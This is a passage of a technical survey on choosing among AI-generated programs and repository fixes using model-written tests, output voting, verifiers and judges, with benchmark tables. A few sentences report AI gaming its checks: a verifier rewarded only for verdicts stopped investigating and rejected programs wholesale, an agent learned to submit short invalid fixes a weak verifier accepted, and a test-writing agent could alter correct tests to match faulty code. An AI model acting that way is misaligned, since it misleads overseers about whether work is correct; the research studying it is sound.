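Chen, Zhang and colleagues sampled 100 programs and 100 continuations of the test prompt for each HumanEval problem. They kept up to five valid tests from each continuation, which gave about 390 tests per problem for Codex002. They removed the examples from the task descriptions because the model could have copied them into its tests. CodeT's accuracy for Codex002 was 65.8% without the examples and 74.8% with them.

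The table shows percentage accuracy on HumanEval for three Codex models. The third and fourth columns of results each use only one of the two factors in the score.

| Model | One greedy program | Output voting | Number of programs only | Number of tests only | CodeT | Any of the 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-cushman-001 | 33.5 | 39.6 | 41.2 | 29.9 | 44.5 | 77.4 |
| code-davinci-001 | 39.0 | 41.6 | 44.4 | 35.0 | 50.2 | 84.1 |
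| Codex002 | 47.0 | 55.1 | 55.9 | 58.4 | 65.8 | 92.1 |

For Codex002, CodeT recovered about 42% of the available improvement and beat output voting by almost 11 points. For the two weaker models, choosing the program that passed the most tests was worse than generating a single program with greedy decoding. With a hundred candidates and many wrong tests, some incorrect program can easily pass the wrong tests. Counting the programs that behave alike guards against this, because a program that passes a set of bad tests but behaves like no other candidate scores low.

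Better tests also helped the weaker models. CodeT's accuracy on programs written by CodeGen, an open model, rose from 36.7% to 47.7% when Codex002 wrote the tests. The number of tests mattered less, and Codex002 still reached 56.5% with at most ten per problem. Most models' tests executed more than 94% of the statements in the reference solutions, so the larger problem was probably wrong expected outputs and missing corner cases.

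CodeT's gains were small on harder tasks. With Codex002, it raised accuracy from 27.2% to 34.6% on introductory APPS problems, but only from 1.8% to 2.2% on competition problems. Its relative gains were smaller when Chen, Zhang and colleagues first discarded programs that failed a supplied example. CodeT then raised introductory accuracy from 43.6% to 49.6% and competition accuracy from 7.0% to 7.9%, but lowered accuracy on CodeContests from 9.9% to 9.6%. The researchers attribute these results to poor tests.

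Chen, Zhang and colleagues also found that 53 of the 164 HumanEval pools for code-cushman-001 contained a correct program outside the top-scoring group. They attribute about 20% of these cases to ambiguous descriptions, missed corner cases and missing import statements, and the rest to the model's failure to understand the task. A model that misunderstands a task tends to write wrong programs and tests that agree with them, which breaks the first assumption.

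### When more tests make the choice worse

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, work out when adding tests helps. They study the rule of choosing the program that passes the most tests, applied to one correct program and one wrong one. A test is correct with probability p_u. The correct program passes every correct test and fails every incorrect one. The wrong program passes a correct test with probability p₀₁ and an incorrect test with probability p₀₀.

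On an average test, the correct program therefore scores p_u, and the wrong one scores p_u p₀₁ + (1 − p_u)p₀₀. The difference between them is

$$\mu=p_u(1-p_{01})-(1-p_u)\,p_{00}$$

The first term is the chance that a correct test catches the wrong program, and the second is the chance that an incorrect test favors it. As the number of independent tests grows, the probability that the correct program wins approaches 1 if μ is positive and 0 if μ is negative.

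Suppose 80% of the tests are correct, and a program with an obvious bug fails half of those but passes 10% of the incorrect tests. Then μ, the share of tests the correct program passes minus the share the buggy one passes, is 0.40 − 0.02 = 0.38, and a modest number of tests should be enough to pick the correct program. Now suppose the bug is subtle, so that only 5% of the correct tests catch it, and 30% of the incorrect tests expect the output the buggy program produces. Then μ is 0.04 − 0.06 = −0.02, and adding more tests makes choosing the buggy program more likely, even though 80% of the tests are still correct.

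Wang and colleagues warn that the method can break down on tasks with only two possible outputs. If a function returns True or False, each input has only one possible wrong answer, so every program that is wrong on that input will pass a test that expects the wrong answer. Their formula also assumes that tests are independent draws, but a model that misreads the task can repeat the same mistake in all of its tests.

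### A false statement in the task

In *Verification Trap*, Feng He, Hejia Wang and colleagues (2026) created such a shared mistake on purpose by adding one misleading sentence to each task description. They tested five models on three benchmarks. For HumanEval+ and MBPP, the sentence said that the input sequence was already sorted. For LiveCodeBench, it said that no input was larger than 100. The hidden tests stayed the same. A control version added a harmless sentence instead.

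For each task, they sampled 64 programs. A model then wrote tests from the same task description, and they selected the program that passed the largest share of these tests. The table shows the largest drop in the accuracy of the selected programs, which occurred with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder on HumanEval+. All values are percentages of tasks.

| Measure | Original task | False sentence added |
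|---|---|---|
| First sample correct | 83.7 | 69.4 |
| Selected program correct | 85.8 | 72.0 |
| At least one of the 64 correct | 90.5 | 84.0 |
| Correct program available but not selected | 4.7 | 12.0 |

Of the 13.8-point fall in selected accuracy, about 6.5 points come from pools that no longer contain a correct program, and about 7.3 come from worse choices within pools that still do. Selected accuracy fell in all 11 combinations of model and benchmark, by 8.4 points overall, while missed correct programs rose by 4.3 points.

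The altered description allows a program to rely on sorted input, but such a program fails the hidden tests because they follow the original task. The experiment therefore represents a user who describes a task incorrectly, and it provides little evidence about how often a model misreads a correct description.

#### The missing counterexamples

A test with an unsorted list can expose a program that works only on sorted ones. On the original HumanEval+ tasks, 40.6% of the list inputs in the 32-billion-parameter model's tests were unsorted. With the false sentence, the share fell to 21.8%, while with the harmless sentence it was 41.8%. On one task about two lists, the chosen program found an even number in the second list and treated all the later numbers as even. None of the tests had the mixture of odd and even numbers that would have exposed this error, and the program was chosen over a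 correct one in the same pool.

To separate the false sentence's effect on the tests from its effect on the programs, the experimenters used the same pools of programs from the 7-billion-parameter model and removed the sentence only from the test writer's prompt. The share of tasks with a missed correct program fell by 2.9, 7.9 and 4.3 percentage points for three test writers. The false sentence therefore harms selection through the tests as well as through the programs.

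Writing more tests from the same misleading prompt hardly helped. On the altered tasks, increasing the 7-billion-parameter model's tests from 5 to 30 left the share of missed correct programs unchanged on HumanEval+ and reduced it by 2.6 points on MBPP. Missing inputs may not be the whole explanation, since about a third of this model's list inputs on HumanEval+ were still unsorted. Some of those tests may also have had wrong expected outputs, which this count doesn't cover.

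#### What other evidence recovered

The experimenters next tried to recover the missed programs for the 7-billion-parameter model on HumanEval+. A small classifier flagged risky tasks from the pattern of passes and failures, without using the hidden tests, and had an AUC of 0.846. For the flagged tasks, the experimenters added programs written with the instruction not to rely on properties such as sorted input.

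| Way of choosing | Selected accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original pool and tests | 77.0 |
| Original tests, with new programs added | 77.7 |
| Prefer a new program if its test score is close to the best | 81.1 |
| Add a model's judgment of how robust each program is | 81.8 |
| Combine several such judgments | 82.4 |
| Any correct program in the original pool | 89.9 |

The last method closed about 42% of the gap to the best possible choice from the original pool. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, read each program without running it. Giving preference to the new programs, without a judge, achieves most of the same gain.

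The prompt for writing the new programs left out the false sentence, a correction that a real user might not be able to make. In the main experiment, the judge also read the corrected task. When the judge read the version with the false sentence instead, accuracy was 80.4% rather than 81.1%, but the judge was still choosing from pools that included the new programs. Evidence from outside the original prompt helped, but part of that evidence was the correct task. Gains were smaller on MBPP (about 3 points) and LiveCodeBench (at most 1.4 points).

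### Training models to write better tests

An ordinary model may write tests that are wrong or too easy, so researchers have trained models to write better ones. In *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write tests for tasks with known solutions. They ran each test on the solution and had the model repair the ones that failed. Then they discarded tests that let wrong programs through and trained an 8-billion-parameter model, CodeRM-8B, on the rest.

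The small model's tests were about as useful as the much larger model's. For programs by Llama3-8B on HumanEval+, selecting with either model's tests gave 72.0% accuracy, compared with 53.6% for a random choice and 65.3% for CodeT. On LiveCodeBench, the trained test writer raised accuracy only from 12.0% to 15.2%.

Ma and colleagues also found that more tests consistently helped. With up to 100 tests per HumanEval+ task, the gains were largest on tasks that the programming model rarely solved. Extra tests had only a small effect in *Verification Trap*. The difference may be because Ma and colleagues' task descriptions contained no planted error, and their test writers were often much stronger than the model writing the programs. In Wang and colleagues' formula, μ was probably positive for most of these tasks.

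Difficult tasks benefit most from extra tests, so Ma and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict difficulty from the programming model's internal activity and gave harder tasks a larger share of a fixed number of tests. This raised scores on MBPP+ by at most about half a point, so improving the tests mattered far more than changing how they were allocated.

Wang and colleagues train one model to write both programs and tests, with a reward based on μ. If all the known-correct programs pass a test, the reward is the number of wrong programs it catches, so a test that accepts every program earns nothing. If any correct program fails, the test receives a penalty equal to the number of wrong programs that pass. Training requires trusted tests for the training tasks, but no reference solutions. After training, the accuracy of single programs rose by 5.3%, and the accuracy of programs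 chosen from 16 candidates using 16 model-written tests rose by 9.0%. The second gain comes partly from the programs being better.

Other methods try to get the expected outputs right. *DuET* (2026) runs newly written programs on a test input, has a model work through pseudocode for the same input, and takes a weighted vote on the output. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) uses CodeT's agreement between programs and tests to discard bad tests. *ATGen* (2025) trains a test writer by adversarial reinforcement learning and reports that its tests gave a programming model a better training signal than those of an earlier test writer, UTGen. The first two methods still depend on agreement among a model's own answers, so a misunderstanding shared by those answers could survive both.

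### Inputs that separate two programs

Most tests don't show which of two similar programs is better, because both programs pass. *S\** uses inputs on which two particular candidates should differ. It first groups the candidates by their outputs on some model-written inputs. For each pair of groups, a model reads one program from each and writes an input that might make their outputs differ. The software runs both programs on that input, and the model uses the actual outputs to pick the better program. The final answer comes from the group with the most wins.

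In the invented pool, comparing A and D might produce the input `[5, 5, 4]`, for which A returns 4 and D returns 5. The model then only has to decide which output fits the description, which is easier than predicting the output of a long program or judging all its code. But if the model overlooks the word "distinct", it will still choose D.

*S\** compares this method with three others on LiveCodeBench. Each pool contained eight programs, which the models had already revised using the supplied tests. All the methods first discarded programs that failed any supplied test. The values are the percentages of tasks solved.

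| Way of choosing | Qwen-Coder-7B | Qwen-Coder-32B | GPT-4o mini | QwQ-32B-Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied tests only | 42.3 | 54.6 | 54.1 | 64.3 |
| Most written tests passed | 42.3 | 57.8 | 55.2 | 65.9 |
| Model's judgment | 42.3 | 55.5 | 56.3 | 68.6 |
| *S\** | 44.5 | 58.3 | 57.3 | 69.7 |

*S\** did best for all four models, but beat the next best method by only 0.5 to 2.2 points. In the paper's results, ordinary written tests gave gains of 1.1 to 3.2 points over supplied tests alone for three of the four models, although the paper says they gave no improvement.

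Fuzzing can also find inputs that make the candidates behave differently, without using a model. It repeatedly alters inputs and keeps the ones that reach new parts of the code. DiffCodeGen, the method in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, groups the candidates by their behaviour on these inputs. The paper reports results competitive with or better than those of other methods, using far fewer tokens.

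In *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning*, Cho, Wang and colleagues (2026) use symbolic execution, which treats the input as an unknown and records the conditions under which a program follows each path through its code. A solver then looks for input values that make two programs behave differently. In one of their examples, ten programs for a contest problem all passed the supplied tests. The solver found the input `[0, 0, -1]`, for which one program returned 1 and another returned 0. The search eventually put the seven correct programs in one group and each of the three wrong ones in its own group.

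The search spends at most 15 seconds on each condition it checks, so it can miss a difference. It also does not determine which behaviour is correct. Cho and colleagues discard programs that fail a supplied test and then choose from the largest group. Without the supplied tests, the number of LiveCodeBench cases in which that group was mostly wrong rose from 78 to 151 across seven models.

### Failing inputs that can be replayed

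A model-written test can lead to a correct program being rejected, and so can a judge's explanation. Deng and colleagues require stronger evidence from their verifier, ARBITER, which reads a task and a program and runs its own experiments in a sandbox. Unless the program has a compile error, ARBITER can reject it only by describing the fault and writing a short script that produces a failing input. During training and evaluation, a separate judge checks that the input is valid and compares the program's output with that of a reference solution.

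The training rewards reflect this requirement. The model earns 0.05 for correctly rejecting a program, 0.05 for a script that runs, 0.10 for a legal input, 0.75 for an input that breaks the program, and the last 0.05 for naming the right kind of failure. When Deng and colleagues rewarded only the verdict, the model largely stopped running experiments, and its tool calls fell from 4.9 per attempt to less than one. Its accuracy stayed between 56% and 58%. Since 85% of the training programs were wrong, it could earn most of the reward by rejecting programs without investigating them.

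With the full reward, the model found a valid failing input for 62.7% of wrong programs, up from 40.6%. On the recent olympiad problems, the accuracy of its verdicts rose from 71.4% to 87.4%. Rejecting every program would score 67%.

A program that fails on a legal input is wrong, but it may still be wrong if the search finds no such input. Confirming a failure is also harder outside the experiment. Anyone can rerun the program and see a crash or a timeout, but recognising a wrong answer requires knowing the right one, and a user choosing among candidates usually has no reference solution.

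Inputs that make a program fail can also guide its repair. GPT-OSS-120B revised its programs for the 2026 informatics olympiad using ARBITER's feedback and reached an expected score of 385.5, above the gold-medal threshold, compared with 334.6 when it had only the contest judge's feedback. Both figures assume 50 submissions per problem.

### Written tests compared with model judgment

Cho and colleagues compare the two approaches on the same pools of ten programs per task, written by seven models of 4 to 20 billion parameters. The model that wrote the programs also acted as the judge and picked the best one. The table gives average percentage accuracy.

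| Choice | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Random program | 75.4 | 56.5 |
| Model's judgment | 76.1 | 56.9 |
| CodeT | 79.3 | 61.1 |
| SRank | 79.8 | 61.3 |
| Symbolic execution | 82.6 | 64.7 |
| Any of the ten | 87.3 | 70.4 |

CodeT beat the judge in 13 of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark. On average, the judge was barely better than choosing at random. But these are small models, and the strongest current models are much better at judging code.

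Symbolic execution ranked first, but it also filtered programs with supplied tests, a step not mentioned in the comparison's description of CodeT. Without the filter, its averages would be about 78.2% and 60.7%, slightly below CodeT's, so most of its lead seems to come from the supplied tests. It did save computing time by needing no further model calls. Writing CodeT's tests for LiveCodeBench took an average of about 41,000 seconds on an H100 graphics processor, while the symbolic search took about 2,600 seconds on an ordinary desktop processor.

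The other comparisons are closer. In the *S\** experiment, counting how many model-written tests each program passed did about as well on average as asking a model to judge the programs. Combining a model's judgment with real outputs did better than either. Ma and colleagues compared CodeT with a general reward model that scores programs without running them. CodeT did better for all four programming models on HumanEval+, but the reward model did better for all four on LiveCodeBench, by 0.3 to 1.2 points. Predicting the right output is harder on contest problems, which may explain why models not trained to write tests lose their advantage there. The test writer that Ma and colleagues trained beat the reward model on both benchmarks for Llama3-8B's programs.

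Deng and colleagues compare how well the same model judges a program with and without a sandbox, measured by the percentage of correct verdicts on the 2026 olympiad programs.

| Model | Easier problems, reading only | Easier, with sandbox | Harder problems, reading only | Harder, with sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66.4 | 85.6 | 64.6 | 65.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 74.9 | 96.3 | 68.7 | 77.6 |

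Running the code helped a lot on the easier problems, but on the harder ones it helped one model much less and the other hardly at all. A sandbox is useful only if the model can think of an input that reveals the bug and work out the correct output for it. A strong model that only reads the code can still outperform a weaker one that runs it, as the best judge without a sandbox did on the harder problems.

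### Reasoning models that test their own work

In CodeT and *S\**, an outside procedure runs the tests after the model has finished its programs. Newer reasoning models can run tests while they are still working. OpenAI trained o1 to write and run code in a secure environment, so it could check whether a program compiled and passed the supplied tests, then correct it before answering. OpenAI trained o1-ioi further to do the same in C++.

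When an answer was hard to check, o3 compared a fast program with a slow one, a strategy that emerged during reinforcement learning without anyone designing it. In OpenAI's example, the slow program tries every possibility, and the test inputs are random strings of up to four letters, using only a and b.

The slow, brute-force program partly solves the problem of wrong expected outputs. In CodeT, the model has to write the output directly after the input, without writing any intermediate steps. The brute-force program computes the output instead, and it is often easy to get right because it can follow the task's definition literally. If the task is to find the second-largest distinct value in a list, the program could go through the list and return a value if exactly one distinct value is larger. It would return 4 for `[5, 5, 4]` and expose the fault in D.

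Both programs still depend on the same reading of the task, so a brute-force version that ignored "distinct" would agree with D. Small inputs also can't show that a program is too slow or runs out of memory on large ones. OpenAI did not test o3 with and without these checks, so we can't tell how much the checks contributed to o3's high contest scores.

In *TDD-Agent* (2026), a model writes tests, then writes a program and runs it against them. If the program passes, the model is prompted to consider stronger tests. If it fails, the model may revise the program, the tests or both. Letting the model change the tests makes sense because some will be wrong, but it could also change a correct test to match a faulty program.

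Model-written tests do not always replace supplied ones. In the *S\** experiments, two rounds of revision with supplied tests raised the accuracy of QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, from 72.6% to 74.2%. Adding model-written tests to the revision rounds did not consistently help.

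## Choosing among fixes to real software repositories

Most programming work changes existing code, whereas a contest program stands alone. SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of 500 repository tasks, uses problem reports from 12 Python projects. For each task, a coding agent (a language model that can run commands and edit files) receives the report and a copy of the project from before its developers fixed the problem. The agent explores the project, edits it, often tests its changes, and submits a list of lines to add and remove. Each attempt produces one candidate fix and a record of everything the agent wrote, ran and saw.

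Most fixes are short. For *SWE-World*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) collected 16,550 tasks from 3,763 Python repositories. The developers' own fixes changed an average of 19 lines in 1.6 files. But those lines can affect a lot of other code, which makes a fix harder to check than a contest program.

### Missing tests and costly environments

A project's existing tests usually pass before anyone fixes the problem, since a failing test would have drawn attention to it. They can show that a fix broke something else, but not that it solved the problem. In the collection by Sun and colleagues, the average task has 42 tests that passed before the fix and must still pass after it, and only two that should change from failing to passing. On SWE-bench Verified, the tests that should change from failing to passing are hidden, so they can't be used to choose a fix.

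Output voting is also hard to apply to repository fixes. It works well when every candidate is a function that takes a list and returns a number. But a fix might change how a server starts or which error a user sees, and two correct fixes may word the error differently.

Running a repository's code requires a working installation of the project, with compatible versions of all the software it depends on. Researchers usually package the installation in a Docker container, an isolated environment that they can copy to other machines. Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) had to install old versions of projects to build the training tasks in *R2E-Gym*. Their script for one library tries Python 3.7, then 3.8, then 3.10, each with a different version of the NumPy library, and stops at the first combination that works. They call the process semi-manual and hard to scale.

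Many projects never build successfully, so dataset makers discard them. Sun and colleagues did not need working installations, so they could include 3,763 repositories. Three earlier collections that did provide working installations covered 10, 11 and 1,429 repositories. A developer choosing among fixes to their own project normally has a working installation already, so this problem mainly affects people who train agents or build benchmarks.

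### Two kinds of verifier

*Execution-based verifiers* run two kinds of test on each fix. *Regression tests* are existing tests that should still pass. *Reproduction tests* are written by a model from the problem report. A good reproduction test fails on the original code and passes once the problem is fixed.

*Execution-free verifiers* are models that estimate whether a fix is correct by reading it and, usually, the agent's record. They resemble the classifiers for short programs, but have much more to read. The record may show that the agent reproduced the problem and saw it disappear, or that it gave up on a failing test.

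Jain, Singh and colleagues trained one verifier of each kind. For the first, a 32-billion-parameter model explored the project and wrote a script of ten tests. A fix scored one point for each written test it passed, but only if no other fix in the pool passed more regression tests. Otherwise it scored zero. For the second, they trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 5,700 records, half from successful attempts, to answer YES or NO. Its score for a fix is

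$$s=\frac{P(\text{YES})}{P(\text{YES})+P(\text{NO})}$$

This is a token probability, but the verifier produces it after reading the whole attempt. It does not depend on how likely the agent was to write the fix.

### The R2E-Gym comparison

Jain, Singh and colleagues used their own 32-billion-parameter agent to generate 26 fixes for each SWE-bench Verified task, and ran the test-writing model seven times per task.

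| Choice | Tasks solved (%) | Share recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 34.4 | 0 |
| Execution-free verifier | 42.8 | 28 |
| Execution-based verifier | 43.7 | 31 |
| Both combined | 51.0 | 55 |
| Any of the 26 | 64.4 | 100 |

Each verifier levelled off at around 43% as the pool of candidate fixes grew. Combining them produced a gain almost equal to the sum of their separate gains, which suggests that they mostly fail on different tasks.

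The tests were ineffective mainly because they did not distinguish between fixes. For most tasks, fewer than 20% of the tests separated the best correct fix from the best wrong one. Many tests passed on the original code, so they did not reproduce the problem. Many others failed even on the developers' fix, mostly because of bugs in the tests. A few tasks also had toxic tests, which favour a wrong fix over a correct one. These made up as much as 10% of the tests on some tasks.

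The execution-free verifier can tell almost any two fixes apart because its score is a continuous number, but the agent's commentary may influence that score. For one wrong fix to SymPy, a mathematics library, the passages that received the most attention inside the model included the agent's claim that the fix worked. Attention is only weak evidence of what determined the score. The researchers got stronger evidence by training a verifier on the fixes alone. Its selected accuracy was 37.6%, compared with 42.8% for the verifier that also used the record of the agent's work. The researchers take this as a sign that the verifier relies on the agent's commentary. However, the record also contains the results of real commands, and the higher accuracy shows that it is useful evidence on average.

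The combined method first keeps the fixes with the highest execution-free scores. It then adds each remaining fix's test score to its execution-free score and picks the fix with the highest total. Since test scores are whole numbers and the execution-free score lies between 0 and 1, the execution-free score only breaks ties between fixes with the same test score. A fix that passes seven tests and has an execution-free score of 0.3 beats one that passes six and has 0.9, but loses to one that passes seven and has 0.4.

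Each part of the method helped. Accuracy was 49.8% without the initial cut and 47.4% with regression tests but no written tests. It was 48.8% when the written tests came from Agentless, an earlier system that did not explore the project before writing them. More tests could also be a better use of computation than more fixes. With 16 fixes per task, accuracy was 47.6%. Adding five more fixes raised it to 48.4%, while adding five more runs of the test-writing model raised it to 49.3%.

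### Reproduction tests by newer models

Much stronger models still write tests that reject many correct fixes. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write tests for 619 repository tasks and ran them on 82,579 fixes, about a third of them correct. The last column of the table gives the share of tasks on which the tests reproduced the problem, accepted every correct fix and rejected every wrong one. All values are percentages.

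| Test writer | Wrong fixes rejected | Correct fixes accepted | No mistakes on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 88.57 | 50.20 | 9.21 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.74 | 62.19 | 7.92 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.91 | 66.76 | 7.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.12 | 76.47 | 5.49 |

The last column is a harsh standard, since the average task has about 45 correct fixes and 89 wrong ones, and a selector only needs to rank one correct fix first. Lu and colleagues also removed tasks on which their test writers consistently reproduced the problem, so these figures come from harder cases than typical bug reports.

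One of their examples concerns Caddy, a web server that failed to start when a setting listed more than one network address. GPT-5.6-sol's test failed on the original code and passed on the developers' fix, as it should. But it didn't check the order of the addresses, which the official tests do, so it accepted a wrong fix. It also rejected a correct fix because it required an error message when the list was empty, which the official tests don't. The problem report mentions neither the order nor the empty list, so some of the apparent mistakes in the table may be disagreements about unspecified behaviour.

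### Predicting test results without running them

Sun and colleagues tried to get the benefit of tests without an environment to run them in. They trained models on real test results to predict what a test run would report. Their verifier receives a fix and the text of the tests, reasons about how the code would behave, and writes a report predicting which tests would pass. It gives the fix a 1 if it predicts that every required test would pass and a 0 otherwise. The researchers averaged three such scores for each fix and selected the fix with the highest average.

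On SWE-bench Verified, Sun and colleagues' agent solved 55.0% of the tasks in one attempt. Using the new verifier to choose among eight attempts per task raised this to 68.2%. In the same comparison, the execution-free verifier from R2E-Gym reached 59.4%, and one from OpenHands, an open-source agent project, reached 59.6%. The new verifier remained below oracle accuracy, but Sun and colleagues describe the gap as much smaller than for the other two verifiers. They plot the oracle curve without stating its values.

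The comparison is unfair, however, because the new verifier's prompt includes the developers' fix and the hidden tests, while the other two verifiers judge the agent's record without either. Nobody has a reference fix for a bug that is still open, so the 68.2% shows only how well a model can simulate a test run when it already has the answer, not how well the method would choose in practice.

Even then, the 32-billion-parameter verifier gave the correct verdict on only 75.4% of attempts, and a 72-billion-parameter version on 77.0%. In a smaller experiment, reasoning before the verdict raised accuracy from 57.8% to 71.2%. When the researchers trained an agent using a verifier that gave verdicts without reasoning, the agent began to submit short, invalid fixes that the verifier accepted.

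Agents also solve fewer tasks when they work from predicted results instead of real ones. MiniMax-M2.1, an open model, solved 68.4% of the tasks when its commands really ran and 60.2% when the best of the trained models predicted their output, again with the developers' fix in the prompt.

### The cost of reading every attempt

An execution-free verifier can use a lot of compute even though it runs no code, because an agent's record is often tens of thousands of tokens long. Han, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured token use in *LatentSift* for DeepSWE-Preview, an open 32-billion-parameter agent. Its standard procedure scores all the fixes with an execution-free verifier, keeps half, runs regression tests and written tests on those, and uses the verifier's scores to make the final choice. With 16 fixes per task, generating the fixes took about 850,000 tokens and choosing one took about 1,035,000.

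Han and colleagues replaced the first reading with *hidden states*, the lists of numbers inside the model from which it computes its next token. The agent has already produced these while working. At each step t, their method compares the agent's state with stored states from 1,383 successful and 1,383 failed attempts on other projects. If d₊ is the distance to the nearest state from a success and d₋ the distance to the nearest from a failure, an attempt scores

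$$q=\frac{\sum_t t\,(d_-(t)-d_+(t))}{\sum_t t}$$

A higher score means the attempt looks more like past successes. Later steps count more. The method calculates q separately for the agent's reasoning, its commands and the results it saw, and uses the worst of the three rankings. It averages that ranking with a simple trained score, also based on hidden states, and keeps the top half of the fixes.

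The new filter reduced the tokens used for choosing by 62%, to about 392,000, while accuracy rose from 59.26% to 60.06%. It was only somewhat better than chance at keeping correct fixes. Where the pool contained a correct fix, the filter kept at least one 97.7% of the time, compared with 93.2% when half the fixes were discarded at random. For the agent from R2E-Gym, keeping the attempts with the fewest steps gave 47.60% accuracy, close to the hidden-state filter's 47.73% and above the original verifier's 46.56%. The same rule compared less favorably with the alternatives for DeepSWE-Preview, where its accuracy was 58.39%.

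Hidden states are closer to the generator's own confidence than a separate verifier's score is, but they are not token probabilities. The method learns to interpret them from attempts that the researchers had already tested. *EGSS* (2026), short for entropy-guided stepwise scaling, uses entropy to guide the search for candidate fixes on SWE-bench.

### Stronger judges and a smaller gap

General-purpose models can also judge fixes without special training. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) ask a model to compare two attempts and score each on a 20-point scale. They then average all possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each, instead of using the score it writes. If the model gives 60% probability to a score of 12 and 40% to 16, the attempt gets 13.6. This avoids ties, which occurred in 27% of comparisons with ordinary scores on a benchmark of command-line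 tasks.

On SWE-bench Verified, Kwok and colleagues chose among three fixes from different models. The selected fixes solved 78.2% of the tasks, compared with 76.1% for the three models on average and 76.8% for the best of them. Judging the fixes therefore added only 1.4 points over always choosing the best model.

Sunkaraneni and colleagues had critics accept or reject each of GPT-5.4 nano's eight fixes for a task, then compared the accepted fixes in pairs. With one comparison per pair, the procedure solved 75.5% of tasks at $0.97 per task. With three, it solved 76.2% at $1.10. A published result for a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, was 76.4% at $1.05, though the prices are not strictly comparable. Of the tasks that the full procedure failed, 89% had no correct fix among the candidates.

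For a fixed pool of fixes by Qwen3.6-27B, giving a judge access to the rest of the repository raised the accuracy of its selections from 67.0% to 69.6% and the share recovered from 24% to 40%, but each judgment took longer.

The next table adds results from *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026), which used the method of Kwok and colleagues to choose among three attempts, with the agent's own model as the judge. Results are percentages of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, except in the last column.

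| Study and agent | Fixes per task | One attempt | Selected | Oracle | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain, Singh and colleagues, R2E-Gym-32B | 26 | 34.4 | 51.0 | 64.4 | 55% |
| Sunkaraneni and colleagues, GPT-5.4 nano | 8 | 67.0 | 76.4 | 79.0 | 78% |
| Kwok and colleagues, three models | 3 | 76.1 | 78.2 | 84.4 | 25% |
| Zou and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | 72.6 | 74.3 | 80.6 | 21% |
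| Zou and colleagues, MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 | 75.5 | 75.9 | 82.2 | 6% |

Better agents have left less room for selection to improve results on this benchmark. The gap between one attempt and the oracle fell from 30 percentage points in 2025 to between 7 and 12 in the 2026 studies, partly because the later studies used smaller pools. One percentage point is five tasks, so it takes several runs to tell a small improvement from luck.

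### Checking only some of an agent's steps

Choosing among complete attempts requires running all of them, which adds to the cost. For MiniMax-M2.7, making three attempts and judging them cost 3.5 times as much as making one, for a gain of 0.4 points. Zou and colleagues instead choose among possible next actions during a single attempt.

The researchers trained a small verifier, with 4 billion parameters, to score an action before the agent carries it out, so the verifier has to predict the action's effects. If the score is below a threshold, the agent's model proposes alternatives and the verifier picks the best. Otherwise, the agent goes ahead. To create the training data, the researchers ran several possible actions from the same point, and GPT-5.6 scored them after seeing the results.

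| Method | MiniMax-M2.7, solved (%) | Relative cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, solved (%) | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 75.47 | 1.00 | 72.60 | 1.00 |
| Choose among three attempts | 75.85 | 3.50 | 74.30 | 4.19 |
| Agent's model checks every step | 75.27 | 3.35 | 72.67 | 3.99 |
| Small verifier checks selected steps | 77.20 | 1.09 | 74.27 | 1.13 |

The small verifier triggered a comparison on fewer than 4% of steps. More checking did not help, and timing seems to matter. In preliminary single runs with MiniMax-M2.7, the agent solved 76.6% of the tasks with checks only on the steps where it was finishing its work, and 75.0% with checks on every fifth step. Telling the agent that a verifier would choose among its proposals, and asking it for varied ones, reduced the share solved to about 70%, apparently because this disrupted how it normally works.

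Good checks can save money by keeping an agent from wasting steps, but the savings rarely cover the cost of checking every step. Zou and colleagues calculate that at typical prices, even with a free verifier, checking every step would break even only if it shortened attempts by 42%. The largest reduction they saw was 19%.

The savings over choosing among complete attempts are large enough to be convincing, but the gains in accuracy are less certain. For MiniMax-M2.7, the reported ranges with and without the verifier overlap (77.20 ± 0.87 and 75.47 ± 1.40), and the researchers chose its threshold using 202 tasks. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which kept a fixed threshold, the ranges come close but do not overlap. Without its special training, the small model still reached 76.93% with MiniMax-M2.7, at 1.20 times the original cost, so most of the apparent gain did not depend on that training. The cost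 figures exclude the cost of running the small verifier.

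## What model confidence adds once programs have run

Running the candidates often leaves more than one plausible choice. Several programs may pass every supplied test, the two largest groups may tie, or one group may contain both correct and incorrect programs. A model's confidence might help in any of these cases. To measure how much it helps, an experiment must apply confidence, tests and voting to the same pools, separately and together.

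### Likelihood, tests and voting on the same pools

Li, Fernandes and colleagues ran such an experiment in *DOCE* (2024) with CodeLlama-7B, a small open model. They sampled 50 programs per task, at temperature 1.6 for HumanEval+ and MBPP+ and 1.2 for LiveCodeBench. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. "Likelihood" is a program's length-adjusted probability, which ranks programs in the same order as the mean log-probability. "Tests" means discarding every program that fails a supplied test, and "voting" is MBR-Exec, the vote on outputs.

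| Choice | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random program | 30.2 | 41.9 | 13.3 |
| One greedy program | 39.0 | 44.8 | 13.4 |
| Likelihood | 38.7 | 42.6 | 16.3 |
| Coder-Reviewer | 40.5 | 43.1 | 15.9 |
| Voting | 49.5 | 57.8 | 23.7 |
| Voting and likelihood | 49.4 | 58.1 | 24.2 |
| Tests | 59.7 | 60.8 | 29.6 |
| Tests and likelihood | 60.4 | 59.7 | 32.5 |
| Tests and Coder-Reviewer | 61.3 | 60.2 | 32.2 |
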